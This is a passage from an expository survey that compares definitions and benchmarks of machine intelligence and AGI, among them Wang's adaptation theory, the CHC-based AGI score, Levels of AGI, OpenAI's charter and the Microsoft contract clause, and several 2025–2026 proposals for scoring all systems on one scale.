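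Wang (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, notes that a new model version usually fixes some earlier failures. Developers produce that improvement, so it adds nothing to the S′ of the old model. It could count towards the developer and its models as a single system, since *A General Theory of Intelligence* allows that an institution can be an intelligent system.

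### Whether success should count for more

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge and too few resources is a key marker of intelligence. They also agree that success alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a nematode worm can thrive on simple strategies in a stable environment. But they think his definition risks excluding two kinds of intelligent system.

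Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light on overcast days and a record of its own movements. They also describe a "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothing. They think most people are Fragile Geniuses, because most people would struggle to find food or treat an injury without their culture's knowledge and technology. Crosby and Shevlin would keep shortage central but give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it performs them.

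Wang's work suggests replies to both examples. *A General Theory of Intelligence* attributes inherited behaviour to instinct and learned behaviour to intelligence, however complex the behaviour is. The bee's inherited behaviour therefore doesn't count as intelligence, but learning the landmarks around its hive does. The composer adapted by learning to write symphonies, and trying to cope with daily life also counts as adaptation, even when the attempt fails.

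These replies don't cover an expert that learned everything it would ever need and then stopped learning. It has nothing left to adapt to, so Wang's definition puts it in the same class as a calculator, although most people would still call it intelligent.

Wang's measure also reintroduces success as a criterion. S(t) is a score for solving problems, so S′(t) measures improvement, not attempts. If the environment changes faster than a system can follow, its score may fall even though its experience supported every adjustment. Wang can answer that a test provides evidence of intelligence but does not define it. This answer is consistent, but anyone who wants a numerical measure of intelligence will have to count successes, much as Crosby and Shevlin recommend.

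### Verdicts on the comparison systems

| System | Wang's definition |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | Not intelligent |
| ELIZA | Not intelligent |
| Chess engine | Not intelligent |
| AIXI | Not intelligent, because it has unlimited resources |
| NARS | Intelligent, to an unmeasured degree |
| Frozen language model | Not intelligent across conversations, adapts briefly within one |
| Language-model agent | Partly meets the definition, depending on its memory and program |
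| Adult human | Intelligent |

Block's lookup table is the extreme case, with a high S and an S′ of zero. A chess engine can divide its remaining time among its moves, so it may manage one scarce resource, but it accepts only chess problems.

NARS qualifies as intelligent under Wang's definition because he designed it around that definition. Its classification is no more independent evidence of intelligence than AIXI's ranking first under the formula it maximises. Wang would rate one version of NARS above another if it had a richer internal language, more rules of inference, more senses or better use of time and memory, but not if it had only been trained better.

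Adult humans meet all three conditions and go on learning, though the definition gives no figure for how intelligent they are.

The agent's classification can change even if its model doesn't. If the surrounding program erases the agent's notes after every job, nothing it learned on one job carries over to the next, so it gets the same classification as the frozen model.

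## Comparison with human abilities and human work

Universal intelligence, Chollet's formula and Wang's definition all apply to people, but none of them measures what share of human abilities a machine has. Researchers and companies usually discuss that question under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the breadth and skill of a human being. They disagree about which people to compare a machine with, which tasks to include and how well the machine has to perform them.

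### A test battery built on CHC theory

Psychologists study the structure of human intelligence by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory organises more than a century of such results into layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as induction and reading comprehension. The next layer contains broad abilities, such as working memory, each of which groups narrow abilities whose scores correlate strongly. Some versions put a general factor at the top. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes a version with 17 broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement.

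*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a measure for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult", and scores progress towards it from 0% to 100%. The score has ten components adapted from CHC theory, each worth 10 points and divided into narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or think, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which the test-taker has to infer the sorting rule from feedback.

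| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

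The memory storage tests require a model to remember something from an earlier session, such as a grocery list or the ending of a novel the user showed it the day before. Neither model could do this. In retrieval, both scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented facts that a model presents as true.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores, so newer models had no official score. Some of the progress since GPT-5 could not raise the score, because the scale is designed to stop at human level. GPT-5 already has all 10 points in mathematics, for example, so a successor that solved research problems would score no higher there.

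A score of 100% is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, not someone with a university degree. The sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the Congress of Vienna, so most graduates would probably fall short. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the points for auditory processing, although nobody would conclude that they were less intelligent.

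The battery consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it also allows two graders to give the same model different scores.

### Combining the ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Different weights can change the scores a lot. Someone might leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, and memory storage because software around the model can supply it. GPT-5 would then have 54 of the remaining 80 points, or 67.5%, and GPT-4 would have 24, or 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out some abilities, namely smell, touch and movement, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

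The method of combining the scores affects the result even more than the weights do. A geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, its geometric mean is zero, the same as GPT-4's. If GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise to about 49%, but its ordinary total only from 57% to 58%.

A total lets strength in one ability fully make up for weakness in another, whereas a geometric mean drops sharply if any one score is very low. Hendrycks and colleagues use a total, but some of their remarks fit the geometric mean better. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. For this reason, they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

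The choice between the two methods does not affect which systems count as AGI, because both require full marks in every ability for a score of 100%. They differ only in how they score systems that fall short. The figure of 57% for GPT-5's progress toward AGI therefore depends on which method is used, and it does not measure how hard the remaining 43 points are to get.

Another 10 points can depend on what the grader counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds that use a strength to hide a weakness "capability contortions". A developer can put a whole project into a model's input because the model cannot remember it, or connect the model to a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. The researchers regard neither as a substitute for real memory, and suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights instead. But their tests describe tasks without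 specifying how the system must do them. A language-model agent that saves a grocery list in a file and reads it the next day gives the right answer. A grader who follows the task description would give it the points, but one who follows the warning about workarounds might not.

### Achievement and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai would question the AGI score even if everyone agreed on how to calculate it. They define intelligence, in people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. A valid test therefore needs tasks that are new to the test-taker, who ideally should not know what type of question to expect. If the test-taker has studied or practised, the score shows achievement rather than intelligence, and exceptional performance after long practice shows expertise.

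Practice can raise a person's test score without improving the general ability behind it. A typical adult can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once. Two college students raised this to 68 and 82 digits with about 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. In a separate study, training people to remember digits did not help them remember letters. Practice also raises scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of 36 visual puzzles that many psychologists consider one of the best measures of reasoning. In one experiment, people took it three times at intervals of about 45 days and solved about two more puzzles each time. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategies, and found no improvement in reasoning.

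AI developers routinely train systems on questions similar or identical to those in the tests used to evaluate them. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review of programs that solve Raven's puzzles, which describes the 60 puzzles in the standard version as too few to train on. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was questionable.

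GPT-5's scores give this argument some support. It has 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which depend heavily on studied material, but only 28 of the other 70. Because developers may train on test questions, Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase them or use similar ones. This exposes memorised answers, but it would not satisfy Gignac and Szodorai, because a rephrased question is still of a type the model was trained on.

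Gignac and Szodorai's requirement that an intelligence test be new to the person taking it is hard to apply consistently. They give a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous" as an example of objective scoring in an intelligence test, yet people can define the word only if they have met it before. They could reply that nobody studied for that test, but then the same question would measure intelligence in one person and achievement in another, depending on how each had prepared. A language model has trained on so much text that almost any written question resembles something it has seen, so the requirement could disqualify every written test. That is a good reason to distrust a high exam score, but it is not evidence that the model cannot handle anything new. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to meeting the requirement, although practice on similar games could still help.

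Gignac and Szodorai also reject the definitions of Chollet and Wang. They consider adaptation too broad, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning. This objection doesn't apply to Wang's definition, which covers only information-processing systems and attributes inherited responses to instinct. Gignac and Szodorai consider learning too narrow, because it is only one of the 17 broad abilities in their version of CHC theory. This is a real disagreement, as GPT-5's results show. GPT-5 loses 10 points on the AGI score because it can't store new information, but it still scores 57%. Wang treats the same inability as a reason to deny that a system is intelligent at all.

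### Levels of AGI

A single percentage doesn't show whether a system is moderately good at everything or very good at a few things. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that grades performance and generality separately. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had defined universal intelligence with Hutter. They considered only what a system can do, not how it does it, and left out physical tasks. The table shows where they placed systems in 2023, using the level names from their 2025 revision, which changed "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

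| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
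| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

SHRDLU is a simple rule-based program from 1971. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and Morris and colleagues say it does this better than the world's top scientists. On Mechanical Turk, people do small online tasks for pay, so the service can handle almost anything but contains no AI.

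Under the framework's generality criterion, a system that excels only at a narrow task does not count as generally intelligent. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people had treated chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after which chess suddenly mattered less. The framework still rates Deep Blue's performance highly but classifies the system as narrow.

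Morris and colleagues give a general system the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. For levels above Emerging, they compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of people literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, they considered the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore classified them as Emerging AGI.

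Suppose a test has ten tasks. One system reaches the 99th percentile on four of them and the 40th on the other six, while another reaches the 55th on all ten. The first system is rated only Emerging and the second Competent, even though the first has the higher average, at about the 64th percentile.

The result also depends on what "most" means. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, and decline to give a figure. A system that reaches the skilled median on 80% of tasks is Competent if a simple majority is enough, and Emerging if the requirement is 90%. Morris and colleagues have not fixed the list of tasks either. They want it to include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think, but leave open whether a system must pass any of these to qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*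 (2026) credits the framework with treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but finds that it needs a more exact link between percentiles and levels and has no set procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks.

Another criticism, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, is that the framework's two columns treat generality as a choice between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. These levels would separate a program that plays only chess from one that can also translate and write software, even if neither could do most of what people do.

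A calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than anyone, so by performance alone it belongs at Level 5 with Stockfish. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they do not regard it as AI. Yet a calculator and Stockfish both follow fixed procedures, and the framework has no test for which procedures count as AI. Such a test would probably have to depend on how the program works, which the framework was meant to avoid considering.

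Published classifications of newer models have changed less than the models' abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), put GPT-4.5 at the Emerging level. The September 2025 revision by Morris and colleagues still lists no general system above Emerging. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) equates AGI with the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. All three predate the models that scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard program in late 2026. Those models might well qualify as Competent if reaching that level on a simple majority of tasks is enough, but Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark that could confirm this.

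### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition covers a wide range of realistic tasks, and employers already watch closely who does them well. Morris and colleagues acknowledge these advantages but object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. They also grade autonomy separately from ability, since people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. The charter's threshold is closest to Exceptional AGI in their framework.

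The charter does not specify how to count work. Suppose an economy has 80 clerks who each earn $40,000 a year and 20 lawyers who each earn $200,000. The lawyers hold 20% of the jobs but earn $4 million of the $7.2 million total, or 56% of the pay. An AI that can do only the lawyers' work therefore does "most" of the work when measured by pay, but not when measured by jobs. The reverse is true of an AI that can do only the clerks' work. AI can also change these figures, since the price of a service may fall once machines can provide it.

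It is also unclear whether OpenAI's definition covers physical work. An AI without a robot body cannot clean a hotel room, however well it reasons. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, describes a common view of AGI as the point where AI can match humans at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that such definitions do not specify whether the comparison is with an average person, a randomly chosen one or the best at each task. They also describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which an AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is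 an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to "AGI", and by his definition it would arrive once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, which specifies how to count jobs that differ in pay.

### AGI in a contract

For several years, OpenAI's definition of AGI had legal consequences. Under an agreement between the two companies, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison traces the wording (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

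Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but defining AGI by a profit threshold gives strange results. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A weaker model with no competitors might cross the threshold while a price war keeps a very capable one below it. Fletcher and Khan note that it is also unclear what "generate" means. If ordinary profits from products count, reaching AGI is largely a matter of time. A model that earned $10 billion a year would qualify as AGI in its tenth year without any change to its abilities. Fletcher and Khan add that a contractual threshold can reward the companies for putting off declaring AGI or staying vague about what their systems can do.

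In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft would keep a licence to its models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already part of the April terms.

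In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". Fletcher and Khan report that Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model a score of 27% on their measure of AGI.

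### The argument that AGI has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiments. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument and includes replies from philosophers and other readers.

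Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think people can recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They argue that, by this standard, there is already more evidence that current language models have general intelligence than anyone demands of a person.

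Tim Maudlin replies, as Block did, that a lookup table could do the tasks without being intelligent. He also denies that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in existing machines. A shopper can tell by looking that an apple grew on a tree, but should stop trusting appearances after learning that someone has filled the shop with convincing fakes. Similarly, people who know that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should give that text less weight as evidence of intelligence.

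This is a sound objection to judging machines and people by output alone. But a machine's origin alone does not show whether it is intelligent. A language model solves some problems whose answers nobody wrote down, whereas a lookup table contains only answers its makers have already worked out. Evidence about how the model finds its answers could count for or against calling it intelligent.

Daniel Story finds an inconsistency in the comment. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it an anthropocentric bias to require that a machine have a body. They argue that people would consider an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but points out that it might not meet their definition because it would lack some human abilities, such as motor control. Whether it meets the definition depends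 on whether controlling a body is a cognitive task. The version of CHC theory that Gignac and Szodorai describe includes such abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out.

Will Conner objects that Chen and colleagues dismiss agency as a requirement too quickly. General intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions accurately. Conner thinks this asserts the conclusion without arguing for it. The example shows that accurate answers are valuable without agency, but someone who considers agency essential will deny that such an oracle has general intelligence.

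The two sides disagree most clearly about learning. Chen and colleagues argue that a model's need for huge amounts of data does not make it less intelligent, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi answers that the gap is too large to treat as a difference in speed. She argues that a child learns a language from so little data that it must be recognising patterns, whereas a model relies on quantity. Chollet would reject the chess example, because under his definition the master who learned faster is more intelligent.

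The comment also seems to conflict with GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. Another commenter, David Duffy, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who cannot recall earlier conversations, and does not think this deficit rules out general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that amnesia is a severe impairment, but a geometric mean of their ten abilities could give an articulate patient with total amnesia a score of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of intelligence.

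Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Kenny Easwaran questions this assumption and doubts that Turing would have made it. Easwaran thinks Legg and Hutter, whose scale gives humans no special status, make the best case for a universal kind of intelligence.

### Verdicts on the comparison systems

| System | AGI score | Levels of AGI | Gignac and Szodorai | OpenAI's charter |
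|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | High on short typed tests, zero on sound and images | Depends on whether it counts as AI | Achievement at most | Not AGI |
| ELIZA | Close to zero | Emerging, narrow | Not intelligent | Not AGI |
| Chess engine | Close to zero | Exceptional or Superhuman, narrow | Achievement | Not AGI |
| AIXI | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| NARS | Close to zero when new | Emerging at most when new | Intelligent where it succeeds at new tasks | Not AGI |
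| Frozen language model | 57% for GPT-5 | Emerging in published placements | Mostly achievement | Not AGI |
| Language-model agent | Up to 10 points more if its notes count as memory | At least as high as its model | Depends on how new its tasks are | Unsettled |
| Adult human | High, usually below 100% | Emerging or Competent, depending on the tasks | Intelligent | Not met by any individual |

Block's lookup table could earn most of the points for general knowledge and mathematics, where typed answers are enough. Gignac and Szodorai would give it no credit for intelligence, since no question it can answer is new to it.

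These tests cannot classify AIXI because nobody can run it. A close approximation would start with no general knowledge and no English, so it would fail most of the tests at first, and its later results would depend on what it had learned from its environment. NARS has the same disadvantage. Because the tests measure what a system can do now, they favour systems that have already been trained.

GPT-5's 57% overestimates what a frozen, text-only language model would score. Hendrycks and colleagues graded a version that could also process images and speech. Those abilities earned it 10 points, and a text-only model would lose at least that many. The agent's extra points for memory depend on the grader, as explained above. The agent also has the strongest case for meeting the charter's autonomy requirement, but there is no agreed way to determine whether it outperforms people at most valuable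 work.

Adults rank lower than one might expect on scales that use humans as the standard. Most people cannot program, speak Finnish or read an X-ray, so on a long list of specialised tasks, an individual may fall below the median for skilled adults on most of them and rank as Emerging. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. No single person meets the charter's definition either, because no one outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The definition therefore fails Carnap's requirement of similarity, and is better understood as describing a point at which AI would transform the economy.

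## Recent proposals for one scale covering all systems

Scales that use people as the standard work badly for systems unlike people. The AGI score stops at human level and can't sensibly be applied to a search engine or a thermostat. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 instead each start from a property that any system might have: how often it fails before it succeeds, how compactly it produces its outputs, how far it changes the odds of unlikely events, or how well it predicts the future and benefits from its predictions.

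### Failures before success

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, propose the Survival Game, a test modelled on natural selection. They imagine the members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer a question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species survives if somebody answers correctly before its members run out. In the test, a system likewise keeps trying until it finds a correct answer. Its score is the number of failures, and lower, more consistent scores count as more intelligence.

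The mean and variance of X determine one of three levels:

- Limited: the mean and the variance are both infinite.
- Capable: the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the number of failures is unpredictable.
- Autonomous: both are finite, so the system can work without supervision.

Real tasks have a finite number of possible answers, but Zhan and colleagues treat the number of attempts needed to try them all as infinite. They then look at how quickly the probability of a run of failures falls as the run gets longer. If the probability of x failures is proportional to x^(−α), the mean is finite only when α is above 2, and the variance only when α is above 3. A system with an α of 2.5 is classified as Capable because its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. It is about 316 times less likely to fail 100 times than 10 times.

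In practice, Zhan and colleagues ranked all the possible answers by the score the system gave them and counted the wrong answers above the right one, rather than having the system make repeated attempts. If an image classifier ranks "wolf" first, "fox" second and the correct answer, "dog", third, X is 2.

On handwritten digits, a linear classifier was Limited, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. On harder tasks, almost every system was Limited, including all the text-search models. The image models had an α of about 1.7 or less, and systems that recommend films, books or products were below 1. Language models with up to 72 billion parameters approached the Capable level in programming and competition mathematics but were far from it in primary-school arithmetic.

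That last contrast probably comes from how the models were tested. In the competition problems, a model saw the question and part of a human solution, and had to predict the solution's next word. In the arithmetic problems, it had to predict the final number straight after the question, without writing out any working. The results therefore don't show that competition mathematics is easier for these models.

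The weakest assumption is that a single human-written answer can represent all the correct ones. If a person wrote "She closed the door" and the model prefers "window", that counts as a failure. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before the reference answer is proportional to the number before any acceptable answer, but acknowledge they have not verified this. The assumption is doubtful for essays, where one point in the text may have hundreds of good continuations and the next only one.

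Systems at the same level can also perform very differently. Suppose a task has 100,000 possible answers and a system has an α of 1.5. When its first answer is wrong, it fails about 240 times on average before succeeding, while blind guessing would fail about 50,000 times. Both are Limited, a level that Zhan and colleagues describe as comparable to blind enumeration. The level depends only on the long runs of failures, so a model that is right first time in 99% of cases can share a level with one that is right first time in half of them.

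Zhan and colleagues projected that a language model would need 10^18 parameters to become Autonomous in mathematics, law or programming, and 10^26 for general text. Loading the larger model would take graphics chips worth 40 million times Apple's market value, and at the historical pace of improvement, hardware would take 70 years to support it. The projection draws a straight line through models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, and extends it by a further factor of more than 10^15. It is also of little use for predicting improvements that don't come from size. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a better guide to recent models, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes, which is closer to trial and error than ranking a list of answers.

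Zhan and colleagues think AI does badly because a small change to a question can require a completely different answer, much as one more grain can set off an avalanche in a sandpile. Avalanche sizes in a simulated sandpile follow the same kind of curve as the failure counts. The researchers infer from this that current AI relies on memorised answers and exploration instead of understanding. This is weak evidence, because many unrelated processes produce such curves.

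### Outputs per bit of description

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, ignores failures and looks at how much a system can do for its size. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where C is the length in bits of the system's program and data, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if having one does not shorten the description of the other. For a neural network, C is the total size of the weights.

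Choi emphasizes how density changes as the domain grows more than its value at any moment. A system "knows" a domain if N can grow without limit while C stays fixed. For example, a multiplication table of the 100 single-digit products needs about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01. Adding 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying gives a method for multiplying numbers of any length. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so the method's density is roughly 6.6n/800. This is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer.

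A rock scores close to zero because it responds in almost the same way to everything. Block's lookup table would need about 10^403 bits to store conversations of 100 words, so its density is about 10^(−400). Choi's formula thus gives a definite condition, whereas Block required only an unspecified "richness". An electronic adding circuit falls in between. It needs more parts to add longer numbers, so its density stays constant, and Choi concludes that it computes addition without knowing it.

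Choi places chess engines, language models and human brains in the class of systems that know their domains, based on arguments about growth rather than measurements. The argument for chess engines is weak because their density rises only if the board gets bigger. A real engine plays on 64 squares, so it is more like the adding circuit.

A bigger weakness is that the formula leaves out correctness. A program that repeats whatever the user types is only a few bits long and gives a different output for every input, so its density rises faster than that of the multiplication method. Choi accepts that a system can meet the criterion while giving wrong answers, and that a source of truly random outputs technically meets it too. Correctness then has to be judged separately for each domain. Choi could answer that the repeating program knows only how to copy. That is reasonable, but telling an intelligent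 system from a trivial one then depends largely on the choice of domain, which is not part of the formula.

### A calculator and a language model

The Survival Game and intelligence density can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a calculator and a language model take a test in which half the questions ask for the product of two ten-digit numbers and the other half need a 100-word answer in English. The calculator is Choi's 800-bit multiplication method. The language model has 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each. On average, the model fails twice before it gets a multiplication right and once before it gives a good written answer.

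| | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per multiplication | 0 | 2 |
| Failures per written question | Never succeeds | 1 |
| Average failures over the whole test | Infinite | 1.5 |
| log N | 66 bits | About 1,400 bits |
| C | 800 bits | 1.6 × 10^13 bits |
| Intelligence density | 0.08 | 9 × 10^(−11) |

The Survival Game ranks the language model first, because half the questions are ones the calculator can never answer. Intelligence density ranks the calculator first by a factor of about a billion, even though the calculation generously counts every string of 100 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary as a possible answer from the model. If the test contained only multiplication, both measures would rank the calculator first.

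Choi would not conclude that the calculator is more intelligent, and describes low density as a consequence of covering many domains. The two systems rank equally on growth, since both count as knowing their domains. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display would rank below the language model, because its domain cannot grow. Choi's framework can therefore rank a calculator above a language model, level with it or below it, depending on whether one compares density or growth and on whether the calculator's domain can grow.

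### Raising the odds of rare outcomes

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, compares what happens when a system acts with what would happen if it did not. The score is

I = (P − δ) / δ

where δ is the probability of a set of rare but valid outcomes under a passive baseline, and P is their probability when the system acts. If a controller raises the chance of such an outcome from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, it scores 499. What counts as valid depends on the domain. It might mean physically possible, grammatical, or a program that runs. Without this condition, random noise would score well, because it produces unlikely outcomes all the time.

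The scores vary so much that Chattopadhyay compresses them by taking logarithms twice, as log₁₀(log₁₀(I + 1) + 1).

| System | Score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|
| Passive matter | 0 | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| GPT-5 writing prose | 6.25 × 10^13 | 1.170 |
| Expert human writing prose | 5 × 10^14 | 1.196 |
| Maxwell's demon | About 10^3146 | 3.498 |

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a gate to separate the fast ones from the slow ones, a separation that would almost never happen by chance.

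Chattopadhyay calculated the two prose scores from assumptions rather than from a writing test. The calculation starts with an estimated 5 × 10^21 interpretable English sentences, all treated as equally likely under the baseline. The target is a set of ten million excellent sentences, assuming about 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. Chattopadhyay also assumes that an expert trying to write such a sentence succeeds almost every time. Dividing the number of interpretable sentences by the number of excellent ones then gives 5 × 10^14.

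GPT-5's score is calculated from the human expert's. Chattopadhyay measured the average unpredictability per character of 4,341 Project Gutenberg books and 197 long pieces by GPT-5, and found 0.77 bits for the books and 0.74 for GPT-5. Over a 100-character sentence, the difference is 3 bits, so GPT-5's score is one eighth (2⁻³) of the expert's.

This step is the weakest part of the calculation, because unpredictable writing is not necessarily good. Random typing is far less predictable than either kind of prose, so the same correction would put it above the expert. Chattopadhyay warns elsewhere in the paper that more random text can be less valid. The correction would also separate human writers from each other more than it separates people from GPT-5. A book at 0.65 bits per character, one standard deviation below the human average, would get 1/4,096 of the expert's score.

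Even with perfect data, the score would not measure intelligence well. A program that prints the same famous sentence every time always hits the target, so it ties with the expert human. The highest possible score also depends on how rare a target the researcher chooses. If the expert had to write 215 excellent sentences in a row, and succeeded every time, the score would exceed the demon's 10^3146. The gap between the human and the demon in the table therefore mostly reflects the choice of tasks.

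Chattopadhyay also argues that a high score requires self-simulation, meaning an internal model of the world that includes the system and its own actions. Suppose a system can make any outcome at most *a* times as likely, and its model correctly identifies a share Φ of the rare valid outcomes. Its score inside the simulation can then be no higher than (*a* − 1) × Φ. If *a* is 100 and Φ is 0.3, the limit is 29.7. But the proof assumes that the outcomes the model misses do not become more likely, which is much of what it is meant to show. The program that prints one famous sentence also gets a very high score, even though it has no model of itself.

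### Prediction and benefit

Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares six kinds of definition using Carnap's requirements and reaches its proposal by elimination. It aims to find a definition that ranks people and AI agents fairly.

| Intelligence as | Main strength | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
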